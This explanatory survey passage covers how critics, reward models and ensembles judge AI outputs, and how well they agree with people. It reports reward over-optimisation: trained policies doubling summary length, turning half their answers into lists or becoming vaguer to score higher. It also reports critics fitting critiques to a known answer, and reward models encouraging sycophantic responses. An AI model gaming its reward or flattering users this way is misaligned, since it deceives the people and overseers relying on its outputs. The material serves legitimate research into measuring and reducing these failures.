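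Critiques are hard to compare when nobody knows what is wrong with the code, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. The contractor described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then rated four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description. They rated each critique's overall quality and whether it caught the bug, missed other serious problems, raised trivial points or invented problems. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used PPO to train the critic to score highly on it. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they knew about a specific bug, and critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

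A long critique is more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to invent one. The researchers managed this trade-off with a search. They made the critic start a comment by quoting a passage, sampled four continuations, kept the two that the reward model scored highest and extended each with another quoted passage. Four rounds produced 28 critiques, from which the search chose the one with the highest

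reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages.

Raising λ gave more thorough critiques with more false alarms. The settings that the researchers tried produced between two and five comments on average.

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, which another person had already noticed, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. By a rough extrapolation, a general model prompted to write critiques would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT without the search.

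Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Contractors preferred the resulting critiques to those of unaided reviewers 60% of the time. The assisted reviewers were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone. They raised fewer invented or trivial problems than it did, but more than unaided reviewers. In overall preference, the assisted reviewers did no better than CriticGPT alone.

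The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem and a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, that person substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second person gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged.

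In one experiment, critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search, did not significantly help contractors judge code. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming contest problem was correct, without running the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were difficult to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They also left open whether labels from assisted reviewers would train a better policy.

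### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria that describes what earns each score. For the summary of the beach post, one criterion might give 5 points for clearly stating the request for tips and 0 for leaving it out. The judge scores each criterion separately, so a developer can see which one caused a low total. A fixed rubric is easy to inspect but may not cover what is wrong with a particular answer.

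*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo et al., 2026) trains one model to write a rubric for each question and answer, with 8.4 criteria on average. For each criterion, a second model gives a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a specific suggestion and a rewritten answer. Human raters compared these tailored rubrics with a fixed list of nine criteria on 240 examples, using a five-point scale. The tailored rubrics scored 3.97 for relevance, against 3.33 for the fixed list, and 4.24 for coverage of the answer's likely faults, against 4.03.

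Unlike CriticGPT, the critic carries out its own suggestions. 73% of its rewrites improved on the original answer, and about 7% made it worse. GPT-5 judged these rewrites, and it had also written the rubrics, scores and rewrites used to train the critic. The critic's scores correlated with GPT-5's reference scores at 0.956, compared with 0.921 when GPT-5 scored the answers again. However, the researchers had kept only examples on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score as GPT-5, which removed many of the hard cases. People rated the rubrics but not the scores, so the correlation shows agreement with GPT-5 rather than with human preference.

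### Accuracy and cost compared

Liu, Wang and colleagues built several judges on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same training data as far as each design allowed. The table shows their accuracy in per cent. PPE Preference contains people's votes between chatbot answers, and PPE Correctness contains tasks with checkable answers.

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
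|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| CLoud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |

The critic scored higher on average, but the reward model predicted people's votes better, and combining 32 votes from the critic closed little of that gap. The reward model also did better on checkable answers, where writing out the steps might seem most useful. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that critics need stronger reasoning to examine such answers properly.

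NVIDIA's results support that explanation. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of judge on about 40,000 human comparisons. They tried to train a critic from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model but failed, so they switched to a 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering. For judges trained on the full dataset, the next table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, where many rejected responses contain small, deliberate errors.

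| RM-Bench category | Reward model | Critic, one judgement | Critic, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.6 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| Mathematics | 82.7 | 91.4 | 92.7 |
| Code | 66.1 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| Safety | 91.4 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Average | 78.5 | 82.7 | 84.0 |

Nearly all of the critic's advantage came from mathematics and code. Some of it may come from the critic's different starting model, which was already good at reasoning. The gap also shrinks to 1.8 percentage points when each kind of judge is trained on the part of the data that suits it best, with the critic at 84.2% and the reward model at 82.4%. Voting helped more on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. With 32 votes, the score of the critic trained on the full dataset rose from 75.1% to 78.6%, while the corresponding reward model scored 68.9%. A reward model gains nothing from repeated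 sampling because it gives the same response the same score every time.

Critics can also do better on tasks where answers can't be checked. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter critic agreed with expert judgements of stories 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet as a prompted judge and 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry reward model. The reward model's score is close to chance, so it may simply have learned little from its training data.

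These gains require much more computing. Wang, Zeng and colleagues estimate that one written judgement takes more than 100 times as much computing as one score from a reward model of similar size, and using 32 votes multiplies that by 32. The summarisation project described earlier needed a million scores for its reinforcement learning. At 200 tokens per judgement, a critic would write 200 million tokens for the same run, or 6.4 billion with 32 votes.

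Better accuracy on fixed pairs may not lead to better training results. Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies against critics that reasoned first and against judges that answered at once. The critics agreed with the gold model more often on fixed pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But according to the same gold model, the judges that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of eight settings. Their policies led by an average of 126 Elo points across all eight, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons.

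The gold model answers without reasoning, so it may favour policies trained by judges that do the same. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the policy trained by a non-reasoning judge in only 42. The researchers also trained the critics by reinforcement learning but trained the other judges to imitate labels, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the writing.

Cost has influenced how developers use critics. In 2025, Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained policies with their reward models and suggested keeping critics for small evaluations. Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek listed using their critic in live reinforcement learning as future work. OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was beginning to bring critics like CriticGPT into its labelling process. There, a critic helps people produce preference labels, which takes far fewer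 critiques than scoring every response during training.

### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

A critique written before a verdict can influence it, but the verdict may still depend mainly on the response being judged. Liu, Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in their version of CLoud. When they sampled several critiques of the same response, the critiques varied a lot but the scores hardly changed. Averaging eight scores raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM. Their version used separate models for writing and scoring, which may have weakened the link between critique and score.

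Other results show that the text does affect the score. Ankner and colleagues' scoring layer did worse after training on another model's critiques, which would not happen if the critiques had no effect on its scores. DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5% without its criteria. But these results are averages over whole benchmarks, so they can't show that a particular reason led to a particular verdict. A more direct test would keep the response fixed, replace one criticism with its opposite and see whether the verdict changes.

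Training does little to reward critics for writing accurate reasons. GRPO rewards a judgement for its verdict, so a critique that reaches the right verdict through a false claim gets the same reward as a sound one. When Liu, Wang and colleagues included the correct answer in the prompt to collect more training examples, the critic sometimes skipped the analysis and wrote a critique to fit that answer, especially on reasoning tasks. Raychev and colleagues suggest that reasoning learned this way may support the right labels on familiar examples but become unreliable when the policy's responses change, though they did not test this.

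Developers can instead evaluate the critic's reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains generative reward models with human critiques, splits a model's critique into separate claims so they can be matched with points that people made. The model that extracts the claims is not given the human critiques or the correct verdict, and it must keep vague and unsupported claims as well as good ones. CriticGPT's comments are more practical to check because each one refers to a quoted passage of code. A programmer can test whether the bug is real without knowing how the critic found it.

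## How often do learned judges agree with people?

Most current judges match 60% to 70% of people's votes between two chatbot answers, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Two people who see the same pair often disagree, and no judge can match them both when they do. A judge's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other.

### How often people agree with each other

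Annotators agree on only about 63% of pairs in Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement among its own annotators on 300 samples and cites a range of 60% to 75% for comparison. Annotators can disagree even with detailed guidance. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), annotators had half an hour of training, then scored Korean responses from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer. Two annotators gave the same score 52.2% of the time and differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time.

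Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why people disagree, using two datasets with several annotators per pair of responses. Annotators preferred different responses, with at least one preference more than slight, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's developers had reported a much higher 0.79 for helpfulness, partly because they had filtered out annotations that Zhang, Wang and colleagues put back.

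The researchers then read a sample of the disagreements and recorded the causes. The table shows the share of disagreements that each main cause contributed to. A disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
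| Technical difficulty of the explanation | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes of disagreement involve taste or an unclear request. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described the database software in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Errors are a less common cause, and they lead to disagreement because some annotators miss them or consider them minor.

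People can agree on how two responses differ and still disagree about which is better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wrote that someone had stolen all his lamps and asked, "how do you think I felt?" One chatbot answered "de-lighted", and the other offered sympathy and suggested calling the police. The user voted for the pun. All seven raters in the study found the pun funnier and the other answer more empathetic, but two preferred the pun, four preferred the sympathetic answer and one made no choice.

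### The highest accuracy a judge could reach

Agreement between people sets a limit on a judge's accuracy, but the limit can be higher than the agreement rate. Suppose that each person picks the more popular response in a pair with probability p. Two people agree if both pick it or both pick the other one, so their rate of agreement is

a = p² + (1 − p)².

A perfect judge would always pick the more popular response and would match a random person's vote with probability p. Solving for p gives

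p = [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2.

If people agree 63% of the time, the perfect judge matches 75% of votes. If they agree 80% of the time, it matches 89%.

This calculation assumes that every pair is equally contentious, which gives the highest limit. At the other extreme, people agree unanimously on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. The perfect judge's accuracy then equals a, because it can only guess on the evenly split pairs. For Anthropic's dataset, the limit therefore lies between 63% and 75%. The best of the 21 language models that Cao and colleagues tested as prompted judges matched 64.2% of the labels in that dataset, which could be close to the limit or about 11 points below it.

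Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a judge's scores distinguish pairs that annotators disagree about from pairs they agree on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better response, and was still 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. A policy trained on such scores gets nearly as much reward for an answer that only one side prefers as for one that everyone prefers.

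### Two ways to build a benchmark

Benchmarks for judges differ in what they count as a correct choice. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which uses people's votes from Chatbot Arena. On that website, users write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and choose between them. PPE contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models, in more than 121 languages. A judge's accuracy is the share of these votes, leaving out ties, where it prefers the answer the user chose. Each pair has only one vote, so PPE can't measure how often users would agree with each other.

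PPE Correctness consists of the checkable tasks mentioned in the last section. One model generated 32 responses to each prompt, and Frick and colleagues kept the prompts that the model answered correctly only some of the time. The errors in this set occurred naturally, unlike the deliberate errors in some other benchmarks.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 without preference votes. In most of its categories, a judge must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two responses. A judge that prefers the correct response to each wrong one 90% of the time would pick it out of all four only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. The table shows how the researchers decided which response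 was correct and the highest score in each category among the leading judges they listed in 2025.

| Category | Prompts | How the researchers identified the correct response | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agreed that it was accurate | 82.9 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirmed that it obeyed a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 55.3 |
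| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among generated answers, then a manual check | 81.1 |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied a rubric for when to refuse | 96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | It answered the original prompt, while the others answered altered versions | 97.6 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 88.3 |

Each question in the last category has several correct answers, such as a question asking for a colour of the rainbow. A judge scores well if it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones.

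A judge can score well on one of these benchmarks and poorly on the other. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model that predicts a range of scores, had the second-best average on RewardBench 2 in 2025, with 76.7%. In Wang, He and colleagues' comparison, it scored 52.3% on PPE's human votes, barely better than chance. RewardBench 2 measures whether a judge can recognise an answer that meets a stated standard, while PPE measures whether it can predict what a particular user will like.

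### Agreement on single answers and on whole models

Developers also use judges to rank language models. Frick and colleagues tested this by ranking the 20 models by how often each won, once according to the judge and once according to the voters. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table shows some of the results from 2024.

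| Judge | Votes matched | Correlation with voters' ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (prompted judge) | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (prompted judge) | 65.7% | 0.97 |
| Eurus-RM-7B (reward model) | 62.0% | 0.65 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 56.6% | 0.95 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro disagreed with more than a third of the votes but ranked the models almost exactly as the voters did. Averaging explains the difference. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to model B's 60% of the time. A judge matches 66% of their votes, and its mistakes are equally likely whichever model the person chose. It then picks model A in

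0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.34 = 0.532,

or 53.2% of cases. The mistakes have shrunk A's lead but not reversed it. With 100 comparisons, luck would still put B ahead about a quarter of the time. With 1,600, it would do so less than 1% of the time. Each model in PPE appears in about 1,600 pairs, so most random mistakes cancel out.

A judge's mistakes don't cancel out over many comparisons if they favour a particular model. If model B usually writes longer answers than model A, a rule that always picks the longer answer will rank B above A, even if people prefer A's answers. Always picking the longer answer matched more human votes than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did, but produced a much worse ranking of the models.

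A judge that ranks models well enough for a leaderboard may therefore still judge individual responses poorly, and best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning depend on those judgments. When Frick and colleagues trained policies with nine of the reward models, accuracy on single votes predicted people's opinion of the policies better than the ranking correlation did. A later section examines this result.

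### The leading scores in 2026

Cao and colleagues tested their 21 prompted judges on samples from 17 datasets. The table compares results on benchmarks that define a correct response and on datasets of human choices. All the tests use pairs of responses, including a two-response version of RewardBench 2, so chance accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Source of the label | Best judge | Average of 21 judges |
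|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | Benchmark | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| JudgeBench | Benchmark | 93.5% | 73.2% |
| IF-RewardBench (following instructions) | Benchmark | 73.8% | 54.7% |
| Summaries, from Stiennon and colleagues' project | Human choices | 72.9% | 60.3% |
| PPE | Human choices | 69.7% | 63.8% |
| Newer Chatbot Arena votes | Human choices | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Anthropic's dataset | Human choices | 64.2% | 60.2% |

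Of the 21 judges, Kimi-K3, a large model from Moonshot AI, had the best score on PPE, at 69.7%. That is only 2 points above GPT-4o's score from 2024, though the two scores come from different samples of the votes. Language models got much better at mathematics and programming over the same period, which suggests that disagreement between voters limits the score more than the judges' ability does. The 21 judges did not include any Claude, GPT or Gemini models, so the best prompted judges may do somewhat better.

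Specially trained reward models have improved more. In Wang, He and colleagues' September 2026 comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored highest, with 78.2% on the four-response version of RewardBench 2 and 70.6% on PPE's votes. The best reward model in Frick and colleagues' table had nearly nine times as many parameters but matched 66.6% of votes. The 2026 comparison leaves out the strongest Skywork models, so 70.6% is not the highest score a reward model has reached. Frick and colleagues warned that benchmark data can leak into training sets, which would make newer judges look better than they are.

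An experiment by Cao and colleagues helps to separate disagreement between voters from judges' mistakes. Each judge compared the two responses in a pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour and level of detail. The researchers then fitted weights for each dataset so that the weighted total best predicted its labels. This raised average accuracy across all the datasets from 66.5% to 72.0%, but accuracy on PPE rose only from 63.8% to 65.8%. Different priorities among the attributes therefore explain little of the gap between the judges and PPE's voters. The rest may come from users' individual tastes, or from qualities that the 87 attributes don't capture.

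### Tasks on which judges remain weak

Judges' clearest weakness is in checking whether responses follow precise instructions, because the labels there don't depend on taste. No judge in Malik and colleagues' 2025 table scored above 55.3% in that category, and Claude Opus 4, which came within a point of the best overall average, scored 41.9%. The average on IF-RewardBench in 2026 was 54.7%, close to a coin toss. A judge can easily miss a single forbidden word in a long, otherwise good response.

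Judges agree with people most often on mathematics. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model predicted the human winner in 87.5% of mathematics pairs, 73.9% of coding pairs and 71.5% of miscellaneous pairs. A public reward model scored 70.8%, 57.3% and 65.5%. Each sample had only 120 to 200 pairs, so differences of a few points could be chance. Voters probably also agree with each other more on mathematics, since many of them will recognise a wrong answer.

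Judges agree with people less often on creative writing. Even the critic trained on expert judgements of stories, described in the last section, disagreed with the experts nearly a third of the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that people's preferences often differ on creative requests, such as one for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", because the choice depends on taste. More training on pooled votes can teach a judge the average taste but not the taste of a particular reader. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests judges on individual preferences in three areas, including art and entertainment. The best judge, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in all three.

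### What judges reward besides quality

Judges can agree about the attributes of two responses and still prefer different ones. In Cao and colleagues' study, two judges that preferred different responses still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons analysed. Agreement was lower for some important attributes, including factual accuracy (64.2%). Many biases therefore come from giving too much weight to an attribute that the judge has identified correctly, such as length.

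A judge can raise its score on a benchmark of human votes by copying human biases, most clearly the preference for longer answers. The longer answer won about 60% of PPE's votes, and a rule that prefers longer answers matched 57.1% of human labels from Chatbot Arena and 57.7% from PRISM, another preference dataset, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Longer answers may sometimes deserve to win because they contain more information. But the same preference lowers a judge's score on tests of correctness. On PPE's tasks with checkable answers, always choosing the longer response was right only 46% of the time. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a similar rule on several public benchmarks for judges and found that it did worse than chance on all of them.

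Judges often favour longer answers more than people do. When voters in PPE chose the shorter answer, GPT-4o agreed with them only 52.7% of the time, compared with 67.7% overall. For Starling-RM-34B, a reward model, agreement fell from 62.9% overall to 39.2%. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), even reward models trained to ignore length gave longer responses higher scores, with correlations between length and score of about 0.27 to 0.37. Human annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large.

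Reward models can favor a well-formatted wrong answer over a plainer correct one. RM-Bench tests for this by varying how polished each response looks, as well as using deliberate errors. The correct response has the more polished style in its easy pairs, and the wrong one does in its hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 was right in 88.9% of easy pairs but only 42.1% of hard ones, which is worse than chance. A newer Skywork model, trained on far more data, scored 97.6% on easy pairs and 93.5% on hard ones, which shows that developers can largely avoid this bias. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the original RewardBench rarely exposes it.

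People differ in their views of formatting, which contributed to between a fifth and a third of the disagreements that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test from Chatbot Arena votes in which people rejected a response at least 1.3 times as long as the other, with at least as much formatting. A judge that has learned only the average preference for long, well-formatted answers will fail on these pairs.

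*Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier findings that human annotators systematically favour sycophantic responses, which tell users what they want to hear, and that reward models trained on such labels encourage these responses. Measuring a judge's accuracy against human votes can't expose this bias. If a user holds a false belief and votes for the answer that confirms it, a judge that picks the correct answer is marked wrong.

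The order of the responses affects many prompted judges but has little effect on people. In *Cheems*, GPT-4o generally preferred the later response, while human annotators showed no significant preference for either position. Cao and colleagues had to exclude 2 of their 21 judges from part of the analysis because the order so often changed their answers about attributes. Developers can detect this bias without human labels by swapping the responses and checking whether the verdict changes. An ordinary reward model can't have this bias because it scores each response separately.

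Judges might also favour text that resembles their own writing, though the evidence is indirect. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people, so models may share preferences that people don't. In an example from Cao and colleagues' study, a user wrote "Hello there Obi Wan Kenobi". One response played the character, and the other explained that it was an artificial intelligence and offered to help. The judges preferred the explanation by 12 to 9, while all six people who made a choice preferred the role-play. The explanation is typical chatbot writing, but the judges may have preferred it for its honesty.

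Some of a judge's preferences come from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The Llama-based models favoured language about agency, such as achievement and independence, while the Gemma-based models favoured language about communion, such as care and connection. The difference remained when the preference data and training method were the same.

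Cao and colleagues found stable differences in the qualities that prompted judges favor. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The weights that best explained one judge's choices had an average correlation of 0.61 with another judge's. Weights fitted to two halves of the same judge's data were much more alike, with a reliability of at least 0.91. A dataset with thousands of voters mixes many people's priorities, while a single judge applies the same priorities to every response it scores.

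## How are several critics combined, and what does combining them gain?

A single judge repeats its mistakes consistently, so developers often use several together. One reason is to cancel errors. A developer who trains five reward models on the same labels hopes that when one makes a mistake, the other four will outvote it. The other reason is to cover several parts of quality, such as helpfulness and safety, with a specialised critic for each. If critics that measure the same thing disagree, at least one is wrong, but a helpfulness critic that gives an answer 9 and a safety critic that gives it 2 may both be right.

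### Rules for combining scores

A group of judges that measure the same thing is called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores r₁ to r_k into one number:

- mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- minimum = the lowest of r₁ to r_k
- penalised mean = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. In this invented example, three critics score three summaries and λ is 0.5. Each rule gives a different winner, shown in bold.

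| | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 9 | 9 | 2 | **6.7** | 2 | 1.2 |
| Summary B | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6.3 | **5** | 4.6 |
| Summary C | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5.3 | 4 | **4.9** |

The mean picks summary A even though critic 3 gives it a very low score. The minimum rejects A, which avoids a mistake if critics 1 and 2 have overrated it but loses the best summary if critic 3 is wrong. The penalised mean picks C, on which the critics agree most. It marks B down because critic 3 scores it much higher than the others do, although no critic scores it below 5.

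Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves each reward model with an arbitrary constant for each prompt. These constants don't change the ranking by mean, because they add the same amount to every response. But a reward model with a very low constant would supply the minimum for every response, and the other members would have no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small term, η(r_chosen + r_rejected)², to the training loss. This term pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, which determines the constant.

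### Two founding studies of ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles prevent over-optimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising while real quality falls. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, instead of human annotators to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators.

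They then picked the best of up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, while the minimum and the penalised mean did not. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also took a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which also limited how much the policy improved. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well in most cases.

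The spread of scores within the ensemble helps explain why the rules for combining them gave different results. When the policy was trained on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance between the five scores grew about 2.5 times, because the policy was finding responses that some members overrated. With a penalty on disagreement, the variance grew by only about 20%.

Testing an ensemble on randomly flipped labels favours it, because the flips have no pattern. Human labels also contain consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and every reward model trained on them can learn the same bias. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For the third, they trained judges to check whether summaries of news articles were consistent with the originals.

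Researchers pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times per task. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Within each set of 25, accuracy on held-out labels was nearly the same. On Reddit summaries, for example, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs, and 57% of the time if they came from the same run.

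The researchers therefore built two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. The table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the starting policy when using the largest reward models and averaging their scores.

| Judge | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble from one pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble from five pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |

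A larger reward model judged these comparisons, and no people rated the results. That model was trained on the same human labels as the ensembles, so it may share some of their mistakes. As a check, the researchers prompted PaLM 2, a general language model, to compare responses. Its judgments also favoured both kinds of ensemble over single reward models, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds on assistant answers.

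In this study, the mean usually did at least as well as any other rule. For summaries it reached 90.0%, compared with 88.3% for the minimum. The best rule seems to depend on the kind of error in the labels and models, but the choice of rule mattered less here than how varied the ensemble's members were.

In reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common with single reward models and rarest with ensembles from five pretraining runs, but even those could not prevent it when their members were small. All the members also rewarded certain changes in the policies' writing. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about 50% of answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and included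 fewer numbers, presumably because a vaguer summary contains less that can be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble disagree about responses close to the boundary between good and bad in their training data, where small differences between the models matter. Far from that data, the models may all extend the same pattern wrongly. When that happens, the ensemble assigns a high score with little disagreement among its models.

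### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running an ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much computation as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by giving a single reward model three scoring layers, which share all the computation before the last step. In a test that used a larger reward model's scores as the gold standard, this design reduced over-optimisation compared with an ordinary reward model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a related method that uses the lowest of the layers' scores to moderate the main score during reinforcement learning.

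Rame, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, merged the models themselves. They fine-tuned several reward models and averaged each weight across them:

θ_merged = (θ₁ + … + θ_M) / M,

where θ₁ to θ_M are the full sets of weights. The result is one network that costs no more to run than any of its members. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally ruin both. It works here because the reward models start from the same pretrained network, and fine-tuning leaves them close enough together that networks on the straight line between them also work well.

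On summarisation, a policy trained with the merged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. That comparison does not show whether averaging weights cancels errors better than averaging scores. Merging also requires all the reward models to share a pretraining run, which rules out the kind of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

### Panels of different language models

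Judges from different companies might make more varied errors than copies of one model. An earlier project, PoLL, found that panels of small, varied language models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. But Kohli (2026) points out in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that PoLL compared the panels with the average judge, whereas a developer could use the best one.

Kohli tested nine prompted judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. The correct answer in all three tests was the majority choice of 100 people. A fourth test used pairs of responses from RewardBench. The last column shows the simulated accuracy of the judges' majority vote if their errors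 were independent.

| Test | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Allowing for item difficulty in the simulation explained only a small part of this gap. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

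Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Errors by two models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting judges by their accuracy closed less than 1% of the gap on MNLI, and none of the stable methods Kohli tried closed more than about 11% on any test.

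A developer needs labelled data to find out which judge is best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice when there is none. The tests also use fixed options, and a judge counts as wrong whenever it disagrees with the majority of the 100 people, even if they were almost evenly split. Judges might err more independently when they write open-ended assessments.

### How many independent judges a group is worth

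Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse why extra judges add so little. Suppose that each of J judges makes errors with variance s², and that any two judges' errors have an average correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error:

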